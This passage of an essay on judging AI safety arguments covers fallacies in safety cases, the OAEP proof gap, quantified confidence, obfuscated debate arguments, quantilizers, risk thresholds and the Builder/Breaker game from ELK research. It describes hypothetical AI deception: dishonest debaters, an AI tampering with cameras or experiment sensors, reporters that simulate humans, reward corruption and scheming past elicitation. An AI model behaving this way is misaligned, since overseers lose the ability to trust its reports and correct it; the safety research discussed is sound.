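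Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater should make us more confident than we were before anyone raised it. That depends on how likely the search was to find a real flaw. Suppose an argument has a 10% chance of containing a fatal flaw, and a reviewer would find such a flaw half the time. If she finds none, the chance falls to about 5%. If her objections could not have revealed such a flaw, the chance stays at 10%, however many she raises and withdraws.

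### Fallacies in real safety cases

Published safety cases also contain bad steps. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) report in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* that two of them independently read three such cases and marked any reasoning they thought was faulty. They then compared notes and agreed on a final list.

| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|
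| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Burying radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing European airspace as a whole | 10 | 8 | 14 |

The most common fault in the first case was evidence that was irrelevant to the claim. For example, the case gave four reasons to believe that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but three of them were only that somebody had specified parts of the training, which would be equally true of a bad design. In the third case, the argument that the whole airspace was safe was based on arguments that each area was safe. It did not cover what happens when a controller in one area hands an aircraft to a controller in the next.

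The two reviewers often disagreed. In the first case, they differed partly because reviewer A marked a repeated error only the first few times, while reviewer B marked it every time. The third case allows a rough estimate of how many fallacies both may have missed. Reviewer B found four of the ten fallacies that reviewer A found, or 40%. If he found 40% of all the fallacies, his total of eight implies that there were twenty, and that both reviewers missed six. If some fallacies are easier to spot, both reviewers will have found the easy ones, and they may have missed more than six.

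Three cases are a small sample, and Greenwell and colleagues chose them partly because people without specialist knowledge could follow them. Two were preliminary documents. The reviewers judged the reasoning, not the safety of the systems, so a fallacy on their list does not mean an aircraft was in danger.

They used this survey and five general lists of fallacies to compile a list of 33 that could plausibly appear in a safety case. They left out formal errors of deduction because a computer can check a purely deductive argument. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) classifies defeaters in a similar way.

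Barrett and colleagues provide a checklist of reasoning errors for AI safety arguments. One is circular reasoning. For example, a developer might cite a test as evidence that AI systems lack some ability when the test's designers assumed they lacked it. Another is equivocation, in which a word changes meaning within the argument. If "uplift" means help to expert hackers in the evidence and help to anybody in the conclusion, the conclusion does not follow.

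### OAEP: a proof with a gap

Experts can overlook a bad step for years, even in a mathematical proof. In 1994 the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway introduced OAEP, a method for building an encryption scheme from a trapdoor permutation. A trapdoor permutation is a function that anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret key can easily reverse. RSA is the best-known example.

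Cryptographers widely believed that OAEP could withstand an attacker who wants to read one encrypted message and can get other messages of his choice decrypted, using each answer to choose the next. They believed this mainly because of a proof, which assumed that the permutation is one-way, meaning that nobody without the key can recover the input from the output. The proof also used the random oracle model, which treats the scheme's hash functions as perfectly random.

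*OAEP Reconsidered* (Shoup, 2000; formally published in 2001) showed that the proof had a gap. Shoup then proved that no standard argument could fill the gap using only the assumption that the permutation is one-way. That assumption was too weak for the conclusion, so writing out a missing detail could not repair the proof.

Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues (2000), in *RSA-OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption*, repaired the proof by assuming that nobody can recover even a certain part of the input. This assumption is stronger than one-wayness, because a function could reveal half of its input and still be one-way if the other half stayed hidden. For RSA, however, the two assumptions are equivalent, since anybody who could recover that part could also recover the rest. The repaired proof rests on the same assumption about RSA as before, but users of other permutations have to make the stronger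 assumption.

So the conclusion about RSA was true even though the 1994 proof was unsound. In an abstract that Ashwood relayed to a mailing list in June 2001, Shoup wrote that RSA-OAEP was secure "essentially by accident, rather than by design", because of special algebraic properties of RSA. The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, added a comment to Moeller's OAEP file that warns of the problem and cites Shoup's paper. Anyone who reads the code can now see which proof to check, whereas the reviewers of Ariane 5 found no justification in the code they reviewed.

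Boldyreva (2009) explains in *Strengthening Security of RSA-OAEP* that the repaired proof also has a weakness. The proof turns any successful attack on the encryption into a method of breaking RSA, but that method may be far less efficient than the attack. Suppose a one-day attack on the encryption yields only a way to break RSA in a billion years. If we already know how to break RSA that slowly, the proof does not rule out the one-day attack. Boldyreva concludes that the proof does not guarantee a very high level of security at practical key sizes.

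### The chance that the argument is wrong

If specialists can miss a gap in a well-known proof for six years, an author should allow for one in her own argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability if his argument is correct. The theory may be wrong, the model may not fit the problem, or somebody may have made a mistake in the arithmetic. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is correct, then

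P(*X*) = P(*X*, given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X*, given not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose that an argument promises a risk of one in a billion, that it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a flaw, and that the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it does. The first term is about 10⁻⁹ and the second is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times what the argument promises, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The author should therefore work on that possibility first:

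| Change | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1 million |
| The argument promises one in a trillion | 1 in 1 million |
| The chance of a flaw falls by half | 1 in 2 million |
| A second, equally good argument has independent flaws | 1 in 500 million |

Ord and colleagues use risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford institute. For the overall risk to be that low, the second term of the formula must also be below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the argument had only a one in a billion chance of being wrong, the risk of disaster if it were wrong would have to be under 10⁻³¹, and it is hard to see how anybody could know that.

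The least certain number in the formula is the risk if the argument is wrong. This is the risk we would estimate from our other reasons to expect safety or danger if we had never heard the argument. It is less than 100%, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion, as RSA-OAEP shows. A critic can make almost any project look alarming by choosing a high figure, but a developer cannot leave the number out, and for a new and powerful AI system it may be large. If it is 10%, and the argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, the overall risk is at least 1 in 1,000, however low the risk would be if the argument were right.

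### Putting probabilities on claims

To get the numbers for such formulas, Barrett and colleagues estimate the probability of each claim that rests directly on evidence, then work upwards. At each step, they either multiply the probabilities, which assumes that the claims are independent, or subtract the sum of the doubts from one. Adams's theorem holds however the claims are related, so the second method does not need independence, although Barrett and colleagues write that it does.

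They try both methods on the argument about the seven-day shutdown. They give its three main claims illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, and allow some doubt about the side-claims. Multiplying the probabilities gives 20% confidence in the conclusion, while adding up the doubts leaves 0% confidence. To reach 95%, each of the seven probabilities in the argument would have to be about 99.3%.

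Some of these numbers are forecasts, such as the probability that executives would switch the system off. For these, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own. Their experts were 50 copies of the language model GPT-4o mini, in roles such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 questions about events after the model's training data ended, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on the website Metaculus, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened.

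Calibration is a weak test, though. If half of the events happen, someone who answers "50%" every time is perfectly calibrated but tells us nothing about which ones will. The panel gave less extreme answers than the people on Metaculus. When the researchers asked it about eight defeaters in a safety case on cyberattacks, it put seven of them between 62% and 73%. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around the further training testers use to bring out its abilities.

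The panel consists of fifty copies of one model, which are likely to share its mistakes. The researchers count it as a strength that the panel's answers varied little when they repeated the procedure, but the panel could give the same wrong answer every time.

Some safety engineers doubt that techniques for quantifying confidence in a safety argument work. Graydon and Holloway (2016) wrote in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* that they knew of little evidence that any such technique would give trustworthy results in practice. They examined 12 proposals, according to Rushby (2017). The inventors had usually shown one example in which the answer looked plausible, and had not tested their techniques in experiments or on historical cases. Graydon and Holloway found counterexamples in which the techniques gave implausible answers. A hypothetical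 method that averaged the confidence in twenty parts of a car would give 95% to a car that had no brakes but was perfect in the other nineteen parts.

Many practitioners share these doubts. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods, and one had a positive view.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2026), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, offer a new method and report that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect it. The method uses different calculations depending on how the claims are related. These include Fréchet bounds, which give the range of possible probabilities when nobody knows whether two claims are independent. If two claims are each 90% probable, the chance that both are true is between 80% and 90%, which is the range to use when an argument depends on both. The chance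 that at least one is true is between 90% and 100%.

A method that avoids the known counterexamples may still fail on others, and the abstract mentions no experiment or historical study of the kind Graydon and Holloway found missing. Bloomfield and Rushby judge an argument mainly by its logic and by how well it survives challenges. They give probabilities a secondary role, using them to weigh cost against confidence and to see where an argument is weakest.

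Comparing scores between arguments can also reward developers for leaving gaps in their reasoning. Adding the missing side-claim to Barrett and colleagues' example improved the argument but lowered the guaranteed confidence from 94% to 74% in my illustrative figures. It is safer to use the scores within a single argument, to find which doubt to reduce first.

### Arguments too long to check

All these methods assume that somebody can examine every step, but an argument may have too many steps to check. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in *Debate update* while studying debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems defend opposite answers to a question, and a human decides which one wins. Because the human cannot follow the whole argument, the debaters break it into smaller claims, choose one, break that up, and continue until they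 reach a claim the human can judge. The researchers had hoped that an honest debater would always lead the human to the other debater's mistake.

In one experiment, researchers had people debate physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither side could find the error. The researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows it is not prime, but finding its factors would take an impractical amount of computing. A dishonest debater can claim it is prime because it has no factor below some number *X* and none above it. If his opponent challenges one half, he splits that half in two and makes the same claim about each part. At least one of his claims is false, but his opponent would have to find a factor to say which. Almost any small range the judge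 checks will contain no factor, so the dishonest debater will appear to be right.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would fool a judge for long, because the honest debater could explain why factors are hard to find. The physics arguments were harder to expose. To build one, the dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He then supports that claim in the same way. If his answer is wrong and he makes ten such claims independently, the chance that all ten are true is about one in 1,000, but neither he nor his opponent knows which are false.

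A judge cannot reject every long argument, because honest ones may be just as long. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust a large argument only if we could find its flaws by checking steps at random. Random checks can find them if the argument is small enough, or if it stays correct unless it has many flaws. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and a judge checks 30 of them. If a single bad step can ruin the argument, she has a 3% chance of finding it. If the argument fails only when at least 100 steps are bad, she has at least about a 96% chance of finding a bad step when it fails.

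*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes different rules. One system, the prover, still breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and only states how probable each claim is. The prover must then pick a claim and say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. If the prover is right about the direction, it gains points in proportion to the estimator's error. Otherwise it loses points. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims, and in the last round a human judges whether the final claim is true.

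Suppose a dishonest prover makes 1,000 claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each claim a probability of 99.9% and still deny that they are all true. If the prover picks one claim and argues that 99.9% is too low, it gains 0.001 points when the claim is true and loses 0.999 points when it is false. These average out to zero, so the prover gains no advantage from a flaw that neither side can find. The critic used to lose if it could not locate the mistake, but the new rules require the prover to show that the estimator's doubts are unreasonable.

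Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computing. They also prove that an honest prover can win, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the claims change the conclusion only slightly. An argument that needs 100 independent claims to all be true is not stable. If the estimator lowers the probability of each claim from 100% to 99%, the probability of the conclusion falls to 37%. An honest prover with a correct but unstable argument can therefore lose. Similarly, a safety argument that relies on many slightly doubtful assumptions gives little assurance.

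An unstable argument makes the method less useful but does not let a false conclusion win. The prover can make an argument stable by supporting each claim with many pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote, but this can let a false conclusion win if the pieces are not sufficiently independent. The rules of the debate provide no way to check independence, so somebody has to establish it by other means. The experiment with 27 student programs shows how easily people can be wrong about it.

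## A conclusion that guarantees something

An author can pass Demski's first four tests by claiming very little. Suppose a city uses an AI controller to set the chlorine dose in its drinking water. The engineer who installed it assumes that the test log is accurate, sees that it records a pass on all 60 tests in the manual, and concludes that the controller passed them all. She has stated her only assumption, it is very plausible, and the step is valid. But the residents want to know whether the water is safe to drink, and they can't learn that from her conclusion.

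Demski's fifth test therefore requires a meaningful safety guarantee. Whether a conclusion is meaningful depends on the decision it has to support. The engineer's conclusion may be enough for deciding whether to pay the supplier, but not for deciding whether to connect the controller to the water main.

### The parts of a guarantee

The engineer could conclude instead that "the controller is safe". This sounds much stronger, but nobody could say what would make it false until she fixes five things:

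1. **The system.** She means version 4.2 of the controller, with two pumps, a chlorine sensor and an operator who can stop it. Otherwise nobody knows if the claim still applies after next month's software update.
2. **The harm.** The plant sends out water with more than 5 milligrams of chlorine per litre for over an hour.
3. **The setting.** The controller runs at the Eastfield plant, on river water between 2 and 25 °C.
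4. **The period.** The claim covers the 12 months after installation.
5. **The probability.** The chance of the harm is below 1 in 10,000.

The claim now reads: "If the Eastfield plant runs version 4.2 with two pumps, a sensor and an operator, on river water between 2 and 25 °C, it has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of sending out water with more than 5 milligrams of chlorine per litre for over an hour in the next 12 months."

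This version shows that the engineer has left out the risk of too little chlorine, which would let bacteria through. The residents could then fall ill while her guarantee remained true. The period matters too. If a company runs 20 such plants for 30 years, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an overdose every year, the chance of at least one overdose is about 6%.

Clymer and colleagues specify the same five things for AI. Their "macrosystem" includes the people and ordinary software around the models, such as contractors who review flagged outputs. It operates in a "deployment setting" for a "deployment window", after which regulators would have to reassess it. They define a catastrophe as devastation of a given severity, such as thousands of deaths, and require its estimated probability to be below a threshold, for example 0.1%.

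### The quantilizer

Demski's example of a meaningful guarantee is the quantilizer, an AI design that the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015. It addresses a problem with systems that always choose the highest-scoring action. If the score leaves out something important, that action may be a disaster. Taylor's example, quoted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), is a system that tries to make money on the stock market without taking into account whether it causes a crash.

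A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under a process people trust, such as an ordinary human trader's decisions. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the best fraction *q*, and chooses one of those at random. With *q* = 0.01, it chooses from the best 1% of what the trader might do.

Suppose the trader is equally likely to make any of 1,000 trades, one of which would crash the market, so the trader has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash. The quantilizer chooses at random among the ten best-scoring trades, so its chance of causing a crash is at most 10%. That is 100 times the trader's risk, but a system that maximised the score would be certain to cause a crash if the disastrous trade scored highest.

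The general proof has two steps:

1. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of *q* under the base distribution *D*. To make their probabilities add up to one, we divide each by *q*. The quantilizer therefore chooses any action *a* with a probability *Q*(*a*) of at most *D*(*a*)/*q*.
2. Let *c*(*a*) be the expected harm from action *a*, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

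Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*) *c*(*a*).

The expected harm from the quantilizer is at most 1/*q* times the expected harm from the base distribution. If *c*(*a*) is the probability that an action causes a catastrophe, the same bound applies to the risk of catastrophe. With a base risk of 10⁻⁸ per action and *q* = 0.01, the risk is at most 10⁻⁶ per action. Over 1,000 actions, the total risk is at most 0.1%. After a million actions the bound reaches 1, so it no longer guarantees anything.

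The proof doesn't rely on a definition of catastrophe, so it holds for every possible way of assigning harm to actions, including harms nobody has thought of. Demski admires it for this in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. The designer also doesn't have to trust any particular action. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple.

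### What the quantilizer still assumes

The designer still has to know that the base distribution is safe. If her only evidence is a clean record, she needs about 300 million recorded actions to show a risk below 10⁻⁸ by the 3/*n* rule. The system must also draw its actions from that distribution, but in practice it would probably draw them from a model trained to imitate people.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why an imitation may not be good enough. The paper studies KL regularization, a related method that penalises a system for departing from a base model's probabilities. In a new situation, a good imitator is uncertain what the person would do, so it gives some probability to actions that the person would never take. Suppose the person would never delete a hospital's records, but the imitator gives the deletion a probability of 1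 in 10,000. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 that draws on the imitator can multiply that probability by up to 100, so it could delete the records 1% of the time. If it drew on the person's actual probabilities, it would never delete them.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an idealised imitator, more training data solves this problem only extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. They also trained a language model with such a penalty and found that it exploited its base model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks for help when uncertain, but nobody can yet run the ideal version, and they lacked the tools to test an approximation.

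The guarantee also assumes that a single action causes each harm. Suppose that four particular trades are harmless individually but would together crash the market, and that the trader has a 10⁻⁸ chance of making all four. Each of the quantilizer's choices can multiply this chance by up to 100, so four choices can multiply it by up to 100⁴, or 10⁸. The limit on the risk then reaches 1 after four actions instead of a million. The designer could avoid this by ranking complete four-trade plans and choosing one from the best 1%, which multiplies the risk by at most 100. But she would need to know the risk of whole plans, and each trade would usually be less profitable than one chosen separately from the best 1%.

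The guarantee also requires the system to remain a quantilizer. MIRI notes that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre under the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its method when it improves itself or builds other systems. An author who relies on the guarantee should therefore assume that the system does neither, or include the systems it builds in her argument.

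### Stronger guarantees need stronger assumptions

A designer who wants better performance can lower *q*, but then the guarantee covers fewer actions. If the base risk is 10⁻⁸ per action and she will accept a total risk of 0.1%, the limits are as follows:

| Fraction *q* | Highest risk per action | Actions covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 10⁻⁸ | 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 |
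| 0.001 | 10⁻⁵ | 100 |

To get back to 100,000 actions with *q* = 0.001, she would have to show that the base risk is 10⁻¹¹, which is a much stronger assumption.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out which other assumptions support which guarantees. He divides the value of an action into the part the score measures and a hidden part it leaves out. In every case he assumes that the hidden part reduces an action's value by at most *k* on average when actions are drawn from the base distribution.

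| Assumption about the hidden part | Strategy with the best guarantee | Highest average hidden loss |
|---|---|---|
| It is never positive | Quantilize | *k*/*q* |
| It is never worse than −*c* | Maximise the score, or imitate | *c*, or *k* |
| None | Imitate | *k* |

Hidden benefits are a problem in the first row because they can conceal hidden losses. If half of the trader's actions do hidden good worth 1,000 and the other half do hidden damage worth 1,000, the average is zero and the trader seems harmless. But a quantilizer might choose only from the damaging half and lose 1,000 every time. The designer can avoid this mistake by counting harm separately from benefit, as the proof above does. The trader's average harm is then 500, and with *q* = 0.01 the limit on the quantilizer's harm is 50,000. That limit is correct but useless, because no action does more than 1,000 of damage.

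Carey also trained approximate quantilizers on three simulated tasks, including a pinball game in which a player can score points by trapping the ball. On all three tasks, the quantilizers did better than systems that maximised the score, but they clearly beat plain imitation on only one. They did somewhat worse than imitation on pinball, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives a lower limit for an exact quantilizer and doesn't predict how well an approximate one will perform.

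In *When to use quantilization*, Carey asks which real tasks meet the conditions. A small improvement on human performance must be enough, people must convey everything important through either the score or their demonstrations, and the system must not make large unseen benefits less common. He leaves open whether any important task qualifies. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

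Other formal work on AI involves the same trade-off. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) studies proxies, which are measures that stand in for what people value. However small the allowed error, some proxy within that limit is catastrophic. The paper notes that not all proxies are catastrophic, so an author who wants a guarantee needs a further assumption, for example about which errors are likely or how hard the system pursues its score.

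An author can also make the conclusion narrower. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops formal arguments about a single component that only makes predictions. The arguments require that nobody has selected the training observations adversarially, and they exclude training that would give the predictor a preference about the future. The limit on risk also depends on how many of the predictors that fit the training objective about equally well are dangerous, and somebody has to estimate that number. Anyone who builds a larger system around the predictor needs a further argument for the rest of that system.

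### How regulators state tolerable risk

Regulators in some older industries state how much risk they will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives two examples. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators regard the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶.

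The aviation figure depends on a count of the ways an aircraft can fail. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the aim is less than one accident caused by the aircraft's systems per 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Engineers assume that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so they divide by 100 to get a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition. Sofema Aviation Services (2024), a training company, explains that nobody should expect a failure this improbable during the whole operating life of all aircraft of one type. If a type flies 50 million hours in total, a failure condition at the limit has about a 5% chance of occurring, but 100 such conditions would cause about five accidents. If the engineers had missed another 200 conditions, all at the same limit, there would be about fifteen accidents.

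Aviation regulators require more than the number, which testing could hardly establish. Under the fail-safe rule, designers must assume that any single component can fail during a flight, however unlikely, and the aircraft must still be able to land safely. The American regulator's guidance, FAA *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), warns that a designer usually needs a combination of such principles. British nuclear operators must likewise show that they have made risks as low as reasonably practicable. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results*, part of a safety report for a new reactor, treats meeting the numerical targets as important support for that argument but not a substitute for it.

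AI developers rarely state a tolerable probability of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that they mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger particular safeguards. A developer who shows that a model is below the threshold, or that the safeguards are in place, still hasn't said how likely a catastrophe is.

Many organisations also assess "marginal risk", the difference a model makes compared with some baseline, but they choose different baselines. A baseline that includes other companies' models can hide a large total risk. If ten companies' models would each give a terrorist the same help, every company can truthfully report that withdrawing its own model would change almost nothing.

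Clymer and colleagues at least give a probability, 0.1%. If the deployment window is a year, that is 1,000 times the level that British nuclear regulators find broadly acceptable, and it applies to thousands of deaths instead of one. However, Clymer and colleagues offer the figure only as an illustration, and they want lower limits for worse outcomes. They borrow this idea from aviation's risk matrix, which combines five levels of severity with five levels of likelihood.

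### What a list of unacceptable outcomes leaves out

Nobody can directly test the claim that a system "won't cause a catastrophe". Clymer and colleagues therefore ask developers to replace it with more specific claims, for example that the system will not develop weapons of mass destruction, or that its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) will not leave the company's server. Developers then use the rest of the safety case to argue for these claims.

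Listing specific outcomes makes the argument easier to examine, because investigators can check whether weights have left a server. But the developer must now assume that no catastrophe can happen without one of the listed outcomes. A model whose weights never leave the server could still give the same dangerous advice to thousands of hospitals. A list that measures harm in deaths and dollars could also miss a gradual loss of human control, which Clymer and colleagues consider among the most extreme risks. They say their own table of example threats is incomplete.

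Their definition of "cause" may also be too narrow, because a system causes a catastrophe only if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without it. Suppose a terrorist uses one company's model to make a weapon, but could easily have used a rival's. The attack was likely either way, so under this definition the first model didn't cause it. If the rival makes the same argument, both companies' safety cases can be true and the attack can still happen. A developer could close this gap by asking whether her system contributed to the catastrophe, regardless of what other systems might have done.

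The aviation rule is less exposed to omissions because it defines the harm by its result, so a failure that prevents a safe landing counts even if no engineer had listed it. An AI developer can do the same by drawing a conclusion about the risk of catastrophe in general and using her list of specific outcomes as one step towards it. Suppose she shows that each of five listed outcomes has a probability of at most 0.01%, but thinks there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe by some route she has not listed. She can then claim only that the total risk is at most 0.55%. Almost all of that comes from the unlisted routes, so she would gain more by looking for them than by making the five listed outcomes even less likely.

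## Searching for counterexamples

People often overlook flaws in their own arguments, so an author may need someone else to look for counterexamples. A counterexample is a possible situation in which one of her assumptions is false, or in which all her assumptions hold but her conclusion is still false. In a safety case, engineers would record it as a defeater.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe this search as a game with two roles. They wrote the report for the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems safe. Builder proposes a way to train an AI system, and Breaker describes how it could go wrong. Each round has five steps:

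1. Builder proposes a training method.
2. Breaker describes a test case, a hypothetical world in which the method might fail.
3. Builder says what she hopes the AI would learn in that world.
4. Breaker describes something bad that the AI could learn instead.
5. Builder may argue that Breaker's story is implausible, for example by asking for more details until it contradicts itself.

If Builder wins the argument, Breaker looks for another counterexample. If Breaker wins, Builder needs a new method. The researchers hope to find either a method that nobody can break on paper, which they could then test in practice, or a counterexample that defeats every method they can think of.

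Demski adopted the game for safety arguments in general, and he treats it as cooperative because both players want a plan that works. Breaker tries to stop them from accepting a bad plan, and Builder tries to stop them from rejecting a good one.

### Five rounds against one plan

Christiano and colleagues apply the game to an imaginary AI that protects a diamond in a vault. In the first round, Builder trains the AI with human feedback. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people rate the predicted videos. The AI then carries out the sequence whose video it predicts they will rate highest. Breaker replies that the AI could swap the diamond for a convincing fake or tamper with the camera. The video would look just as good, so people would give it the same rating.

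Builder notices that the AI could not have predicted the video without some internal record of the swap. In the second round, she therefore adds a "reporter", a part of the model that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" She trains it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hopes it will also answer honestly in harder cases.

For his test case, Breaker supposes that the AI and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The AI's network might record what is at each position in the vault, while a person's has a single variable for where the diamond is. An honest reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call a "direct translator", would look up the positions and convert them into an answer about the diamond. But training could instead produce a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching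 the video would say. The two reporters give the same answers in the simple cases, so they get the same score. If people mislabel 20 of 10,000 cases, the human simulator scores 100% and the direct translator scores 99.8%.

In the third round, Builder asks a person to operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one, but the observers think of only three others and conclude that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that imitates the observers gets the answer wrong. Breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a more careful observer, who checks all 100 weaknesses. It would answer every training question as well as an honest reporter, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

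So in the fourth round, Builder uses AI assistants to teach people the missing science. Breaker replies that even if the assistants are honest, discovering something in a form people can understand may take far more computing power than training a network that merely uses it. This matters because Christiano and colleagues want a method that takes only a little more computing power than training the unsafe AI.

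In the fifth round, Builder has a computer search directly for the change in people's understanding that would let them predict the videos best. Breaker answers that the best predictive model might not contain anything corresponding to "diamond" or "robber", in which case people could not use it to tell whether the diamond is safe.

Christiano and colleagues go on to consider methods meant to favour an honest reporter even when both kinds score the same. They find counterexamples to these methods too, but do not conclude that the problem is insoluble. Builder has still learned that collecting better labels is not enough, which she could not have learned from the first counterexample alone.

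### How Builder can answer

Builder changed the plan in each of these rounds. Another option is to show that the counterexample is impossible. In *My research methodology*, written earlier in 2021, Christiano describes a case he had imagined in which an AI predicts everything by simulating atoms. He then realised that the simulation would have to include the computer running it, so the story contradicted itself. However, a version in which the AI used simpler but unfamiliar concepts was still possible, so he went back to looking for a better method.

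Builder can also keep her first plan and add the assumption that "the AI cannot find a way of tampering that people would fail to notice". Her argument then avoids the counterexample, but she has to defend the new assumption, which becomes less plausible as the AI becomes more capable.

If the assumption is testable, she can run an experiment, such as putting a second camera in the vault without telling the AI and comparing the two recordings. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* warns that experiments can fail for the same reason as the original plan. If the AI has also tampered with the experiment's sensors or equipment, the result may look normal.

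Demski thinks any robust plan for AI safety has to deal with manipulated feedback, because this counterexample comes up so often. When people train an AI with rewards, the rewards fit the lesson they intended, but they also fit the lesson "do whatever produces rewards". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the AI only gets feedback on the situation it is in. If it corrupts that feedback, the feedback will be positive, so the AI can never learn that corrupting it was bad.

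A footnote in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* discusses a remedy that Everitt and colleagues proposed, in which the AI also gets feedback on situations it is not in. People could then describe a case in which an AI manipulates its rewards and give that case a low rating. Demski considers this significant progress but finds another counterexample. If people in one situation judge what the AI does in another, the AI might try to manipulate those people instead.

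### A counterexample is not a prediction

Breaker does not have to believe that his counterexample will happen. Demski says it is an understandable mistake to conclude from the AI alignment literature that researchers are confident that AI systems trained by reinforcement learning will "wirehead", meaning seize control of their own reward signal. In his view, the researchers claim only that rewards cannot rule this out.

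He adds that a plan that relied on AI systems wireheading would be about as hopeless as one that relied on them not wireheading. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, doubted in the comments that the two plans are equally likely to fail, and he may well be right. But if the chance of wireheading were 70%, the first plan would still fail 30% of the time and the second 70%, so neither could support a safety argument.

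Someone who mistakes counterexamples for predictions may also dismiss them too easily. If Breaker says that the vault's AI might fake the video, Builder has to explain why it wouldn't. It isn't enough for her to point out that most AI systems have never faked a video.

### Worst-case play

Christiano and colleagues play the game in a worst-case form, in which a single plausible counterexample defeats the method, regardless of how likely it is. Builder therefore cannot object that real AI systems do not reason with Bayes nets. The researchers agree that real systems are messier, but see no reason why a method that works on messy systems should fail on simple ones.

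They prefer this form because they fear that a method that works on human-level AI systems may stop working soon afterwards, with little warning or time to replace it. It also saves effort, because thinking of one way a method could fail is often easier than working out how it would behave in practice. Christiano guessed there was a 25–50% chance of finding a method for which nobody could tell a plausible story of severe failure.

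Even in worst-case play, some counterexamples do not count. In the vault game, Breaker must show that the AI understands the question, that its answer is clearly wrong, and that it has the information to know the answer is wrong. A dispute about whether a cracked diamond is still "the diamond" would not be enough.

The word "plausible" leaves more room for disagreement. In the comments on *My research methodology*, Rohin Shah asked how Christiano decides that a failure story is compelling enough to abandon a method. Christiano answered that he sets a low bar, treating a story as plausible until somebody shows that it isn't. Another commenter pointed out that a looser standard would let in anything physically possible, while a stricter one would turn the exercise into a study of typical cases. Christiano agreed that there is a spectrum and saw no need to draw a firm line. He expects the best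 remaining failure story to become less plausible as the search goes on. Researchers can then ask why failure seems impossible and try to write the reason down as an argument.

At best, he expects convincing arguments for safety rather than a proof, and some years in which people look for a plausible failure story and do not find one.

### Probabilistic play

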